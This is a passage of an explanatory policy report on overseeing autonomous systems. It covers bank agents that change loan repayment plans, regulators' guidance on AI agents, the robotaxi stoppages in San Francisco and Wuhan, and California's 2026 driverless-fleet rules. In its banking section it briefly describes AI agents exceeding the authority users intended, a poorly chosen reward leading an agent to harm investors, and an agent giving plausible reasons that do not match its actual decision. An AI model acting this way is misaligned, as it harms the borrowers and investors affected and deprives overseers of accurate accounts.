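At $300 a month, the borrower would have cleared the debt in 23 months and paid about $730 in interest. At $180, it takes 41 months and costs about $1,335. The new plan may well be better than default, but it costs the borrower roughly $600 more in interest. An accurate estimate doesn't settle whether the agent may make that trade, or whether the borrower has to agree to it first.

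The agent might also run again every month. If the borrower's income keeps falling and the agent keeps cutting the payment, the payment will eventually reach $60, which covers only the interest, and the debt will never shrink. This could happen even if every estimate is accurate, so the bank needs a rule about the agent's actions, such as a minimum payment or a limit of one change every six months.

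The agent can also make the same mistake on many loans at once. If the salary data feed fails one night and shows no income for 3,000 borrowers, the agent may rewrite all their contracts before the office opens. Testing the agent on past data would not reveal this risk unless someone also tested it with missing data. A daily limit on plan changes, checked before each change, would contain the damage whatever the cause.

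Reversing the changes is harder than restoring a database. By the time staff notice, some borrowers will have paid the lower amount and spent the difference. If the bank reinstates the old contracts, those borrowers fall further behind. Someone needs the authority to correct the plans and a way to do it without penalising people who followed the instructions they received.

| Question | Does validation answer it? | What else the bank needs |
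|---|---|---|
| Is the affordability estimate accurate? | Yes | Nothing further |
| Is it still accurate when unemployment rises? | Yes, through monitoring | Nothing further |
| May the agent alter the contract, or only propose a change? | No | Permissions that the loan system enforces |
| How often may it change the same loan? | No | A limit per loan |
| How many loans may it change in a day? | No | A daily limit and a stop control |
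| Who can reverse a change, and how? | No | A named person and a rehearsed procedure |

SR 26-2 covers the affordability estimate if it comes from a conventional statistical model, but not the agent that acts on it. If the agent works out affordability itself by reading bank statements, the guidance covers neither the estimate nor the agent.

The statement of intended use comes closest to filling the gap, because validators could read "helps borrowers in arrears" and ask what that help involves. SR 26-2 also recognises that a sound model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it. But a statement of intended use, like the online shop's written cap on refunds, does not restrict what the software's account can do.

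### Reasons for refusing credit

US law gives applicants the right to know why a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. This duty is law, so neither SR 26-2 nor the withdrawal of the 1997 credit scoring guidance affects it.

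In a method described in the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a points-based scoring model compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. If an applicant earned 10 points for income against an average of 25, and 6 points for time in the current job against an average of 8, income comes first because its shortfall is larger.

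An agent built on a language model has no such table of points. It can write a plausible reason for any refusal, but neither that reason nor a log of the agent's reasoning necessarily matches what led to the decision. Under the commentary, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In a safer design, a model whose reasons the lender can calculate makes the decision, and the agent only drafts the letter. Scoring applicants is also a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.

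A borrower in arrears has less protection than a new applicant. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for an "adverse action", but its definition of that term excludes actions a lender takes on an account because the account is in default or delinquent. If the agent refuses to lower the $300 payment, the bank may therefore not have to explain why under this rule. Separate rules require most mortgage servicers to give specific reasons when they deny a completed application for a loan modification. For personal loans like the one in the example, the bank would have to adopt such a requirement itself.

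### Regulators that start from the agent's actions

By contrast, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed the risks of AI agents by what the agents might do in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. Agents may act without human validation and approval, or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. Their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, which makes the results difficult to audit. FINRA also warned that agents may mishandle sensitive data, that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge a specialised task needs, and that a poorly chosen reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

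FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to keep a person in the process, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. For the repayment agent, restricting what it can do addresses the third, fourth and fifth rows of the table. FINRA gave no thresholds, and its report created no new legal duties. The report covers brokers, so a bank's loan department would be following the list voluntarily.

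In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published draft guidelines on AI risk management that expressly cover generative AI and AI agents in the same framework as other AI. The guidelines would apply to all the financial institutions MAS regulates. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance includes how much autonomy the AI has and how involved people are. A bank would rate an agent that rewrites contracts as riskier than one that suggests new terms to an employee, even if both used the same model. Like SR 26-2, MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, whereas US regulators have said they will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2.

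On 4 November 2026 one of the three US regulators, the OCC, covered agents after all. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and applies it to the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems that banks already use.

In its framework, the OCC (2026) lets banks classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the technology's sophistication. For example, it notes that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 covers neither system.

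Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent, including the actions the agent can take, the systems it can reach, what it is not designed to do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The risk rating may reflect whether an action is reversible. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and recover. Validation left these questions open in the arrears example.

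The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors and can intervene. A human on the loop needs both the formal authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who reads a log of 3,000 changed contracts the next morning would not qualify. The framework also addresses outside agents that use the bank's own channels, such as one that negotiates a repayment plan for a borrower.

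The framework is detailed but imposes no requirements on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess their AI against the framework. An examiner can ask who may reverse the agent's changes, but a bank without a good answer has not broken any standard in the document.

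### Restraint or a gap?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a May 2026 speech. She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-moving technologies such as AI may need a different approach. Her argument has some merit, because validation works best on a model that stays the same long enough to compare its predictions with what happened. If a bank rents a language model, the vendor may update it several times before the first loans come due. Detailed requirements written for one generation of agents could soon leave banks running tests that no longer detect important failures.

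Banks also keep their existing duties. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes this point about the risks of generative and agentic AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure the systems operate safely. On this view the footnote changes little, because SR 26-2 would not have bound banks even if it had covered agents, and examiners can still act against unsafe practices.

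American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI for themselves. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) summarises a report in which the OCC itself expected that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions". The agencies ask for the most oversight where a model matters most, yet they left out the systems that banks may soon use to make such decisions.

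Some politicians want stricter rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies may make it hard for an examiner who finds a badly controlled agent to get the bank to fix it.

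The gap has narrowed since April. Besides the OCC's framework, the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now gives examiners a set of AI questions, document requests and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). These documents help examiners ask about agents, but they do not require a bank to limit an agent's authority before the agent goes live.

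The regulators' decision to leave out agents is easier to defend for accuracy tests than for the rest of model risk management. There is no settled way yet to validate an agent that can answer the same request differently on two days. But even without one, a bank can list its agents, write down what each may do, have someone outside the development team challenge that list, and test whether staff can switch the agent off. The regulators could have kept those parts for agents and left the statistical tests for later. Extending SR 26-2 to agents unchanged would have done less than its critics suggest, because a bank could have validated the repayment agent's estimates to a high standard and still let it rewrite 3,000 contracts overnight.

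## The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic on a single evening in San Francisco in December 2025, and the same happened in Wuhan in March 2026. Stopping is often the cautious choice for a single car, but the stopped cars blocked junctions, delayed an ambulance and left passengers stuck on an elevated road. A stopped taxi remains in the road, whereas a bank can switch off an agent that rewrites loan contracts and the loans will stay as they are until staff arrive.

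The cars in both fleets act without review, but the operators employ remote staff to help any car that cannot continue alone.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept carrying passengers into the evening. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, later asked what had gone wrong, and Waymo (2026) answered in a filing dated 30 January. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power.

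Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the software also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car stands still until someone replies. According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark lights during the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because the power had failed at its own facilities too. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

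The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars, since the filing works out to about two stops per car.

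Waymo cautions that not all of these stops involved dark signals, so the total does not measure the company's effect on traffic. Some cars were waiting behind a stationary vehicle or at a congested merge, and others had stopped because of erratic driving nearby. The caveat is reasonable, but Waymo did not say how many of the stops did involve dark signals, or how long they lasted. In the total, a car that blocked a lane for half an hour counts the same as one that paused for two minutes. When city supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

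At that hearing, the city's emergency services said dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and at least one caller had waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Sam Cooper of Waymo told the supervisors, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard." SFCTA recorded that at least three of the company's cars got in the way of emergency vehicles. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

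Police and fire crews also had to move some cars themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, objected that crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). California's 2026 rules require operators to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to obey electronic orders that keep cars out of emergency areas.

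### How a cautious rule overloaded the remote staff

The confirmation rule makes sense for one car, because waiting a minute for a reply only delays the passenger, whereas a wrong decision at a junction could cause a crash. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo said that it had introduced the rule during its early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. The software generally handled the junctions well, but the cars shared a limited number of remote staff, and the blackout made many cars send requests at the same time.

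A hypothetical example shows how quickly requests can back up. Suppose a company runs 800 cars and has 20 staff on duty, each of whom takes one minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, or 800 in total, so the staff are busy two-thirds of the time and reply promptly.

In a blackout, each car sends three requests an hour. The staff then receive 2,400 requests an hour, 1,200 more than they can handle. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits half an hour while the staff clear them. Tripling the number of requests has lengthened the wait from about a minute to 30 minutes.

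This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. But a car already waiting at a junction does not send a new request, so the queue eventually levels off. This happens when 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped in the road, because the 400 still driving then send exactly the 1,200 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The wait settles at 20 minutes.

On real streets, the traffic jam can also make the queue for remote help worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking others. If remote staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that has nowhere to go. Someone has to work out which car to free first, which is difficult if the software and the staff treat each car as independent. Smith suspected that poor sorting and assignment of requests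 could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

The operator in the example can add staff, take cars off the road or change the software so that the cars send fewer requests:

| Situation | Requests per hour | Requests the staff can answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 800 | 1,200 | Prompt replies |
| Blackout, no changes | 2,400 | 1,200 | Half the fleet ends up waiting |
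| Blackout, 40 staff instead of 20 | 2,400 | 2,400 | Staff barely keep up |
| Blackout, 400 cars parked | 1,200 | 1,200 | Staff barely keep up |
| Blackout, one request per car per hour | 800 | 1,200 | Prompt replies |

Few companies could find and brief 20 more trained people in the first hour of a blackout. Parking cars is quicker, but it works best before a queue has formed, since about 20 more cars join it in each of the first few minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

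### Waymo's fixes and the argument over a new rule

Waymo told the commission that it had already made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send (last row of the table). At the March hearing, Waymo added that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a way to rank operational problems by urgency.

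Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking. It said its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and that it had already found ways to avoid a repeat. This argument has some merit. Waymo had the alert and the blackout marker working within six weeks, and a regulator would have needed far longer to write a rule. A rule about dark traffic lights might also have required the confirmation requests that caused the backlog.

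Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

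Koopman's diagnosis largely agrees with Waymo's own account, but it weakens the company's case against a rule. Both changes described in the filing concern dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars might also meet rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the street, and a blackout marker would not prevent the requests they would send. Smith described the conditions in San Francisco as unusual but "still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and more requests and breakdowns than remote staff and recovery crews can handle.

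A rule could, without mentioning traffic lights, require the operator to have enough handover capacity for the worst hour it can reasonably expect, and to show that staff would still answer requests within a set time. In the example, that hour brings 2,400 requests. Meeting this requirement with staff alone would take more than 40 people, who would be idle for about two-thirds of an ordinary day. This is a serious cost, and companies could fairly object to a fixed ratio of staff to cars, especially as software improves and cars need help less often.

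But the operator could also meet the requirement by running fewer cars. It could decide in advance that once requests reach 1,000 an hour, the system stops accepting new rides and sends empty cars to park. This trigger resembles the throttle that EU rules require for trading algorithms. The operator could test it by adding simulated requests to the queue on a busy evening and timing the replies.

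Outsiders cannot currently judge whether Waymo would pass such a test. At the hearing, its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when the company would have more capacity. They said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline for first responders, SFCTA reported. The same surge that kept the streets blocked therefore made it harder for the people trying to clear them to reach Waymo. An emergency line needs enough dedicated staff that a surge in other requests cannot delay its calls.

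### The stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had moved from pilot programmes to early commercial operation in Wuhan, a city of over ten million people. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some had stopped on elevated roads and expressways.

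One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. Wang describes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* how a journey that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

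One passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, was told of a network fault and got out, according to a passenger account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button several times, but the system cut off every call. That passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng. The police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

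### What is known about the cause

Early the next morning, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. On 2 April, an official of the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings and the corrections they required. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In July, a Bloomberg article published in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. In September, FintecDaily noted that Apollo Go had still not explained what triggered the failure or how it had changed the system.

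The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected either the cloud connection or a weakness in the algorithms, and thought the fault had activated a "safe stop". By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary carried by Ifeng, presented the lost cloud connection as fact without naming a source.

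The messages passengers heard about a network problem are weak evidence for the same explanation, since an automated system or a customer service agent may repeat a standard phrase before anyone knows the cause. A faulty software update or a bad map could also stop many cars at once. After the Knight Capital loss, any broker could read the SEC's order and look for the same fault in its own systems. Baidu has not publicly explained the Wuhan stoppage, so other robotaxi companies have no comparable account to use.

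The number of cars that stopped shows that the failures were connected. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 800 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour. About one car would get stuck every hour, and a small recovery crew could deal with it. If the cars failed independently, 100 of them would practically never stop in the same hour. When that many do, they almost certainly share a cause, such as a connection failure, a software fault or a local blackout.

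A good safety record for individual cars is therefore little help in judging the risk that one fault will affect many cars at once. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argued that central cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns, and that the companies lacked a clear plan for one. A fault in shared software can affect as many cars as a failed connection. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had entered work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market.

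### China's pause on new permits

Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles some weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, and that the industry ministry and other agencies told local governments to strengthen safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand into more cities. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

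The freeze has ended only in part. Regulators completed an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to Bloomberg's July article. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. According to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026), this permit covers road tests only and does not let Momenta carry paying passengers without a safety driver. Each city also had to complete its own safety assessment before approving new tests.

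In Wuhan, residents saw Baidu's Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, people could book rides in three outlying districts, although users in one of them found that no car came. But in late November, the most recent report, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cited the local authorities as saying that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. It also said that some areas had resumed operations earlier, so it is unclear how much of the city is open to passengers.

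Meanwhile, Baidu's business grew outside Wuhan. Its fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's report on the company's results. The freeze held back expansion across the industry, including at companies whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. This was blunt but defensible as long as nobody outside Baidu knew whether other fleets had the same weakness. It would be easier to judge if the authorities had published the review's findings.

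### When stopping is not a safe state

Engineers often choose stopping as the fallback because a stopped car cannot drive into anyone. But it can still block an ambulance or be hit from behind. The danger depends on the place and the number of stopped cars. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car on a quiet street. But a resident of San Francisco's Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding a single intersection, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

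SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the state a car falls back to a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for this condition. At level 4, the system must reach it by itself, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith considers level 3 arguably the better classification. The distinction matters for a robotaxi because it has no driver on board to take over.

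In San Francisco, the waiting cars stood in traffic until a person replied. They had not reached a final fallback, and quicker replies would have got most of them moving. If the reports of a lost connection in Wuhan are right, extra remote staff would not have helped there, because the cars could not have reached them. An operator therefore needs both enough capacity for handovers and a fallback that works without one.

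Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. A car that has lost only its connection still has its sensors and driving software, so in principle it can drive to a safer place. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, which suggests that it had been able to move. Stopping in the lane may still be the right choice when a car has lost its sensors or its brakes are failing. A single fallback for every fault is simpler to build and test, but it handles a car that has lost only its connection in the same way as one that has lost its sensors.

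China's new safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, addresses part of this. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the standard sets out when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The system must also drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. A draft completed in June was more specific about the problem suspected in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技, it required the system to respond reasonably using what it has on board if the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reported that the final text also covers remote assistance. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

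Pulling over works for one car, but a fleet that pulls over all at once needs a lot of kerb. If each car takes up six metres, 800 cars need 4.8 kilometres of free space. In a dense city centre, they would soon be circling looking for space or stopping in bus lanes and in front of fire stations. On an elevated road, there may be nowhere to pull over before the next exit. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. That required a working connection and people to direct the cars, and both may be unavailable in the next emergency.

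A safe state for a fleet therefore has to remain safe when every car enters it at once. The operator could store a list of suitable stopping places in each car, spread the cars among them in advance and keep routes to hospitals and fire stations clear. Passengers also need a way to call for help, preferably over a different network from the car's, because getting out beside fast traffic is dangerous. The operator could test the plan by cutting the connection to a hundred empty cars early on a Sunday morning and recording where they stop.

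## California's 2026 rules for driverless fleets

On 28 April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides who may run driverless vehicles on the state's roads, adopted new rules for them. It had published a first draft a year earlier, before the San Francisco blackout, but several of the rules address problems that the blackout exposed. The new rules also allow heavy driverless trucks, which California had excluded.

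Robotaxi companies still answer to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle model.

### What a fleet operator must do

A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel, and then without one, before it applies to open a commercial service. Cars must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The testing must cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and hours the system is designed for.

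Fifty test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile stage in ten days. Testing on that scale exposes faults that occur often, but the cars are unlikely to encounter a city-wide blackout in those ten days.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply again before it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a type of road, an area or a vehicle model. The company must then drive at least 25,000 more test miles (for an ordinary car) and update its safety case. New driving software is not one of the seven changes, so an update could alter how the cars behave at dark traffic lights without a new application. EU trading rules, by contrast, require a named person to authorise every substantial update to an algorithm.

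Since 1 July 2026, operators of driverless cars have also had duties toward the emergency services:

| Duty | Time limit | What the limit does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials on a dedicated phone line | 30 seconds | How soon the car moves |
| Answer officials who use the voice link on the car | 30 seconds | How soon the car moves |
| Order the fleet out of an area after an emergency geofencing message, which marks the area as closed | 2 minutes | How soon the cars have left |
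| Stop the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it | None | |
| Let police and firefighters use the manual override, and train them | None | Cars without an override |

The 30-second limit, which applies only to calls from emergency officials, would have helped a caller who spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout. But the backlog in San Francisco began with requests from the cars, and the rules set no deadline for answering those.

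San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected when the DMV dropped a requirement for an exterior indicator to show first responders whether the system was engaged and whether the car would stay stopped. The final rules require an indicator only inside the cabin.

The rules set licence and training standards for remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, and remote assistants, who give the car information or a new goal while the software keeps driving. Remote assistance reverses the roles in advisory use, because the person advises and the machine acts. The company must monitor its cars over a redundant communications network and describe what the cars will do if the connection fails. A failed connection is the suspected cause of the stoppage in Wuhan.

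Operators report quarterly on miles driven, immobilised vehicles and system failures, which are malfunctions that keep the software from driving reliably. These reports replace counts of disengagements, which included every precautionary switch to manual driving. The DMV found those counts uninformative.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts a car stopped in an active lane as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A quarterly report on the San Francisco blackout would therefore have included about 60 immobilisations and left out some 1,500 long stops after which the cars drove on by themselves. An operator could have a severe shortage of remote staff and still report few immobilised cars.

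### The power to restrict part of a service

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, but for most reasons it must give 30 days' notice first. The new rules also let it restrict a service by cutting the number of cars, closing an area or a type of road to them, shortening their hours, forbidding them to drive in certain weather, limiting their speed or requiring a person on board. SFMTA (2025), commenting with San Francisco's police and fire departments, had welcomed this power for problems that do not justify suspending a permit.

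The DMV can impose a restriction at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely unless it acts before finishing its investigation. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has corrected the problem.

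Police officers supply some of the information for these decisions. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about a system under specific conditions, for example that the cars stop safely when they lose their connection. The evidence consists of test results, logs, analyses and records of drills. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim, and usually involves splitting a broad claim into narrower, testable ones.

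The method also requires whoever writes a safety case to look for reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the tests may have been too easy, a step in the argument may not follow, or conditions may have changed since the tests. A good safety case lists these doubts and either answers them or describes the remaining risk.

Safety cases became established in Britain's nuclear industry and spread to other hazardous industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator produce one, and British law has required this since the early 1990s. Operators had to show that they had found and controlled the hazards, whereas earlier rules had mainly specified what equipment to install.

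UL 4600, a standard first published in the United States in 2020, adapts the method to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its main technical author was Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout. The standard lists the subjects that a safety case has to cover, from machine learning to maintenance, and common mistakes to check for, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether each claim still holds once the cars are in service. For example, a company's claim that its staff answer requests within two minutes has failed if the logs show waits of ten, even if nobody was hurt.

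California does not require companies to follow UL 4600, but its definition of a safety case uses the same phrase, a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", which goes back to a British defence standard. The company must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence on five subjects:

- functional safety, or protection against malfunctions
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed
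- AI safety, which covers risks particular to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, or how the company runs the fleet

The backlog in San Francisco would belong under operational safety and the safety of the intended function, because the cars waited for confirmation as Waymo had designed them to. The DMV also lists 14 elements that the description must cover. They include the expected fleet size, how the company rehearses its response to incidents, and details of remote operation, such as what triggers a request for help and how long replies take.

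### A claim about blackouts, worked through

A company might claim that its remote staff can answer every request in time during a city-wide blackout. Its fleet is the hypothetical one from the San Francisco example, with 800 cars and 20 staff who each need one minute per answer. In a blackout, every moving car sends three requests an hour. To make the claim testable, the company defines "in time" as within two minutes.

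The company argues that it can park half the fleet as soon as requests surge, so that the staff can just keep up with the other 400 cars. This argument depends on four narrower claims:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A moving car sends at most three requests an hour | Logs from earlier outages | Those outages may have been small, with less congestion |
| An answer takes one minute | Timed exercises | Answers may take longer when cars block one another |
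| Half the fleet can park quickly | A drill with real cars | Free kerb space may run out |
| Cars and staff stay connected | A test with the main network switched off | Backup batteries at phone masts may run down |

If each answer takes 90 seconds, the staff can handle only 800 requests an hour. That is enough for 266 moving cars, so the company would have to park two-thirds of the fleet.

The word "quickly" raises a larger problem. If parking half the fleet takes ten minutes, up to 100 requests can build up in that time, and a car that sends a new one waits up to five minutes. The claim is then false, even if all the evidence in the table is sound. The company could start parking cars as soon as the power company reports an outage, or change the software so that the cars ask for help less often. It could also make the narrower claim that waits stay under five minutes if no car stops at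 a junction near a hospital, but that would need separate evidence.

A reviewer can find this flaw without knowing how the driving software works, but needs to know how many minutes parking took in the drill. California's rules do not automatically require the company to submit that figure.

### Why the DMV asks only for a description

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department does not prescribe one standard because no single standard covers all of automated driving and engineers use several recognised approaches. The DMV instead asks each company to state which standards and methods it applied and to describe how the evidence supports its safety case. It does not require all the evidence, which it expects to be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV also deleted the word "completed" from the definition of a safety case because companies have to keep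 revising the case throughout a system's life.

The decision not to pick one standard is sensible. A fixed list of tests written in 2020 might have omitted the overload of remote staff, and a company could have passed it and still caused the San Francisco backlog. A safety case requires the company to look for the hazards of its own design. Companies also use different sensors, software and remote operations, so a detailed test that suits one may make little sense for another.

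Asking only for a description is harder to justify. A company that summarizes its own evidence will tend to select the parts that support its claim. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and a description of it would have looked reassuring, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had missed serious fire hazards.

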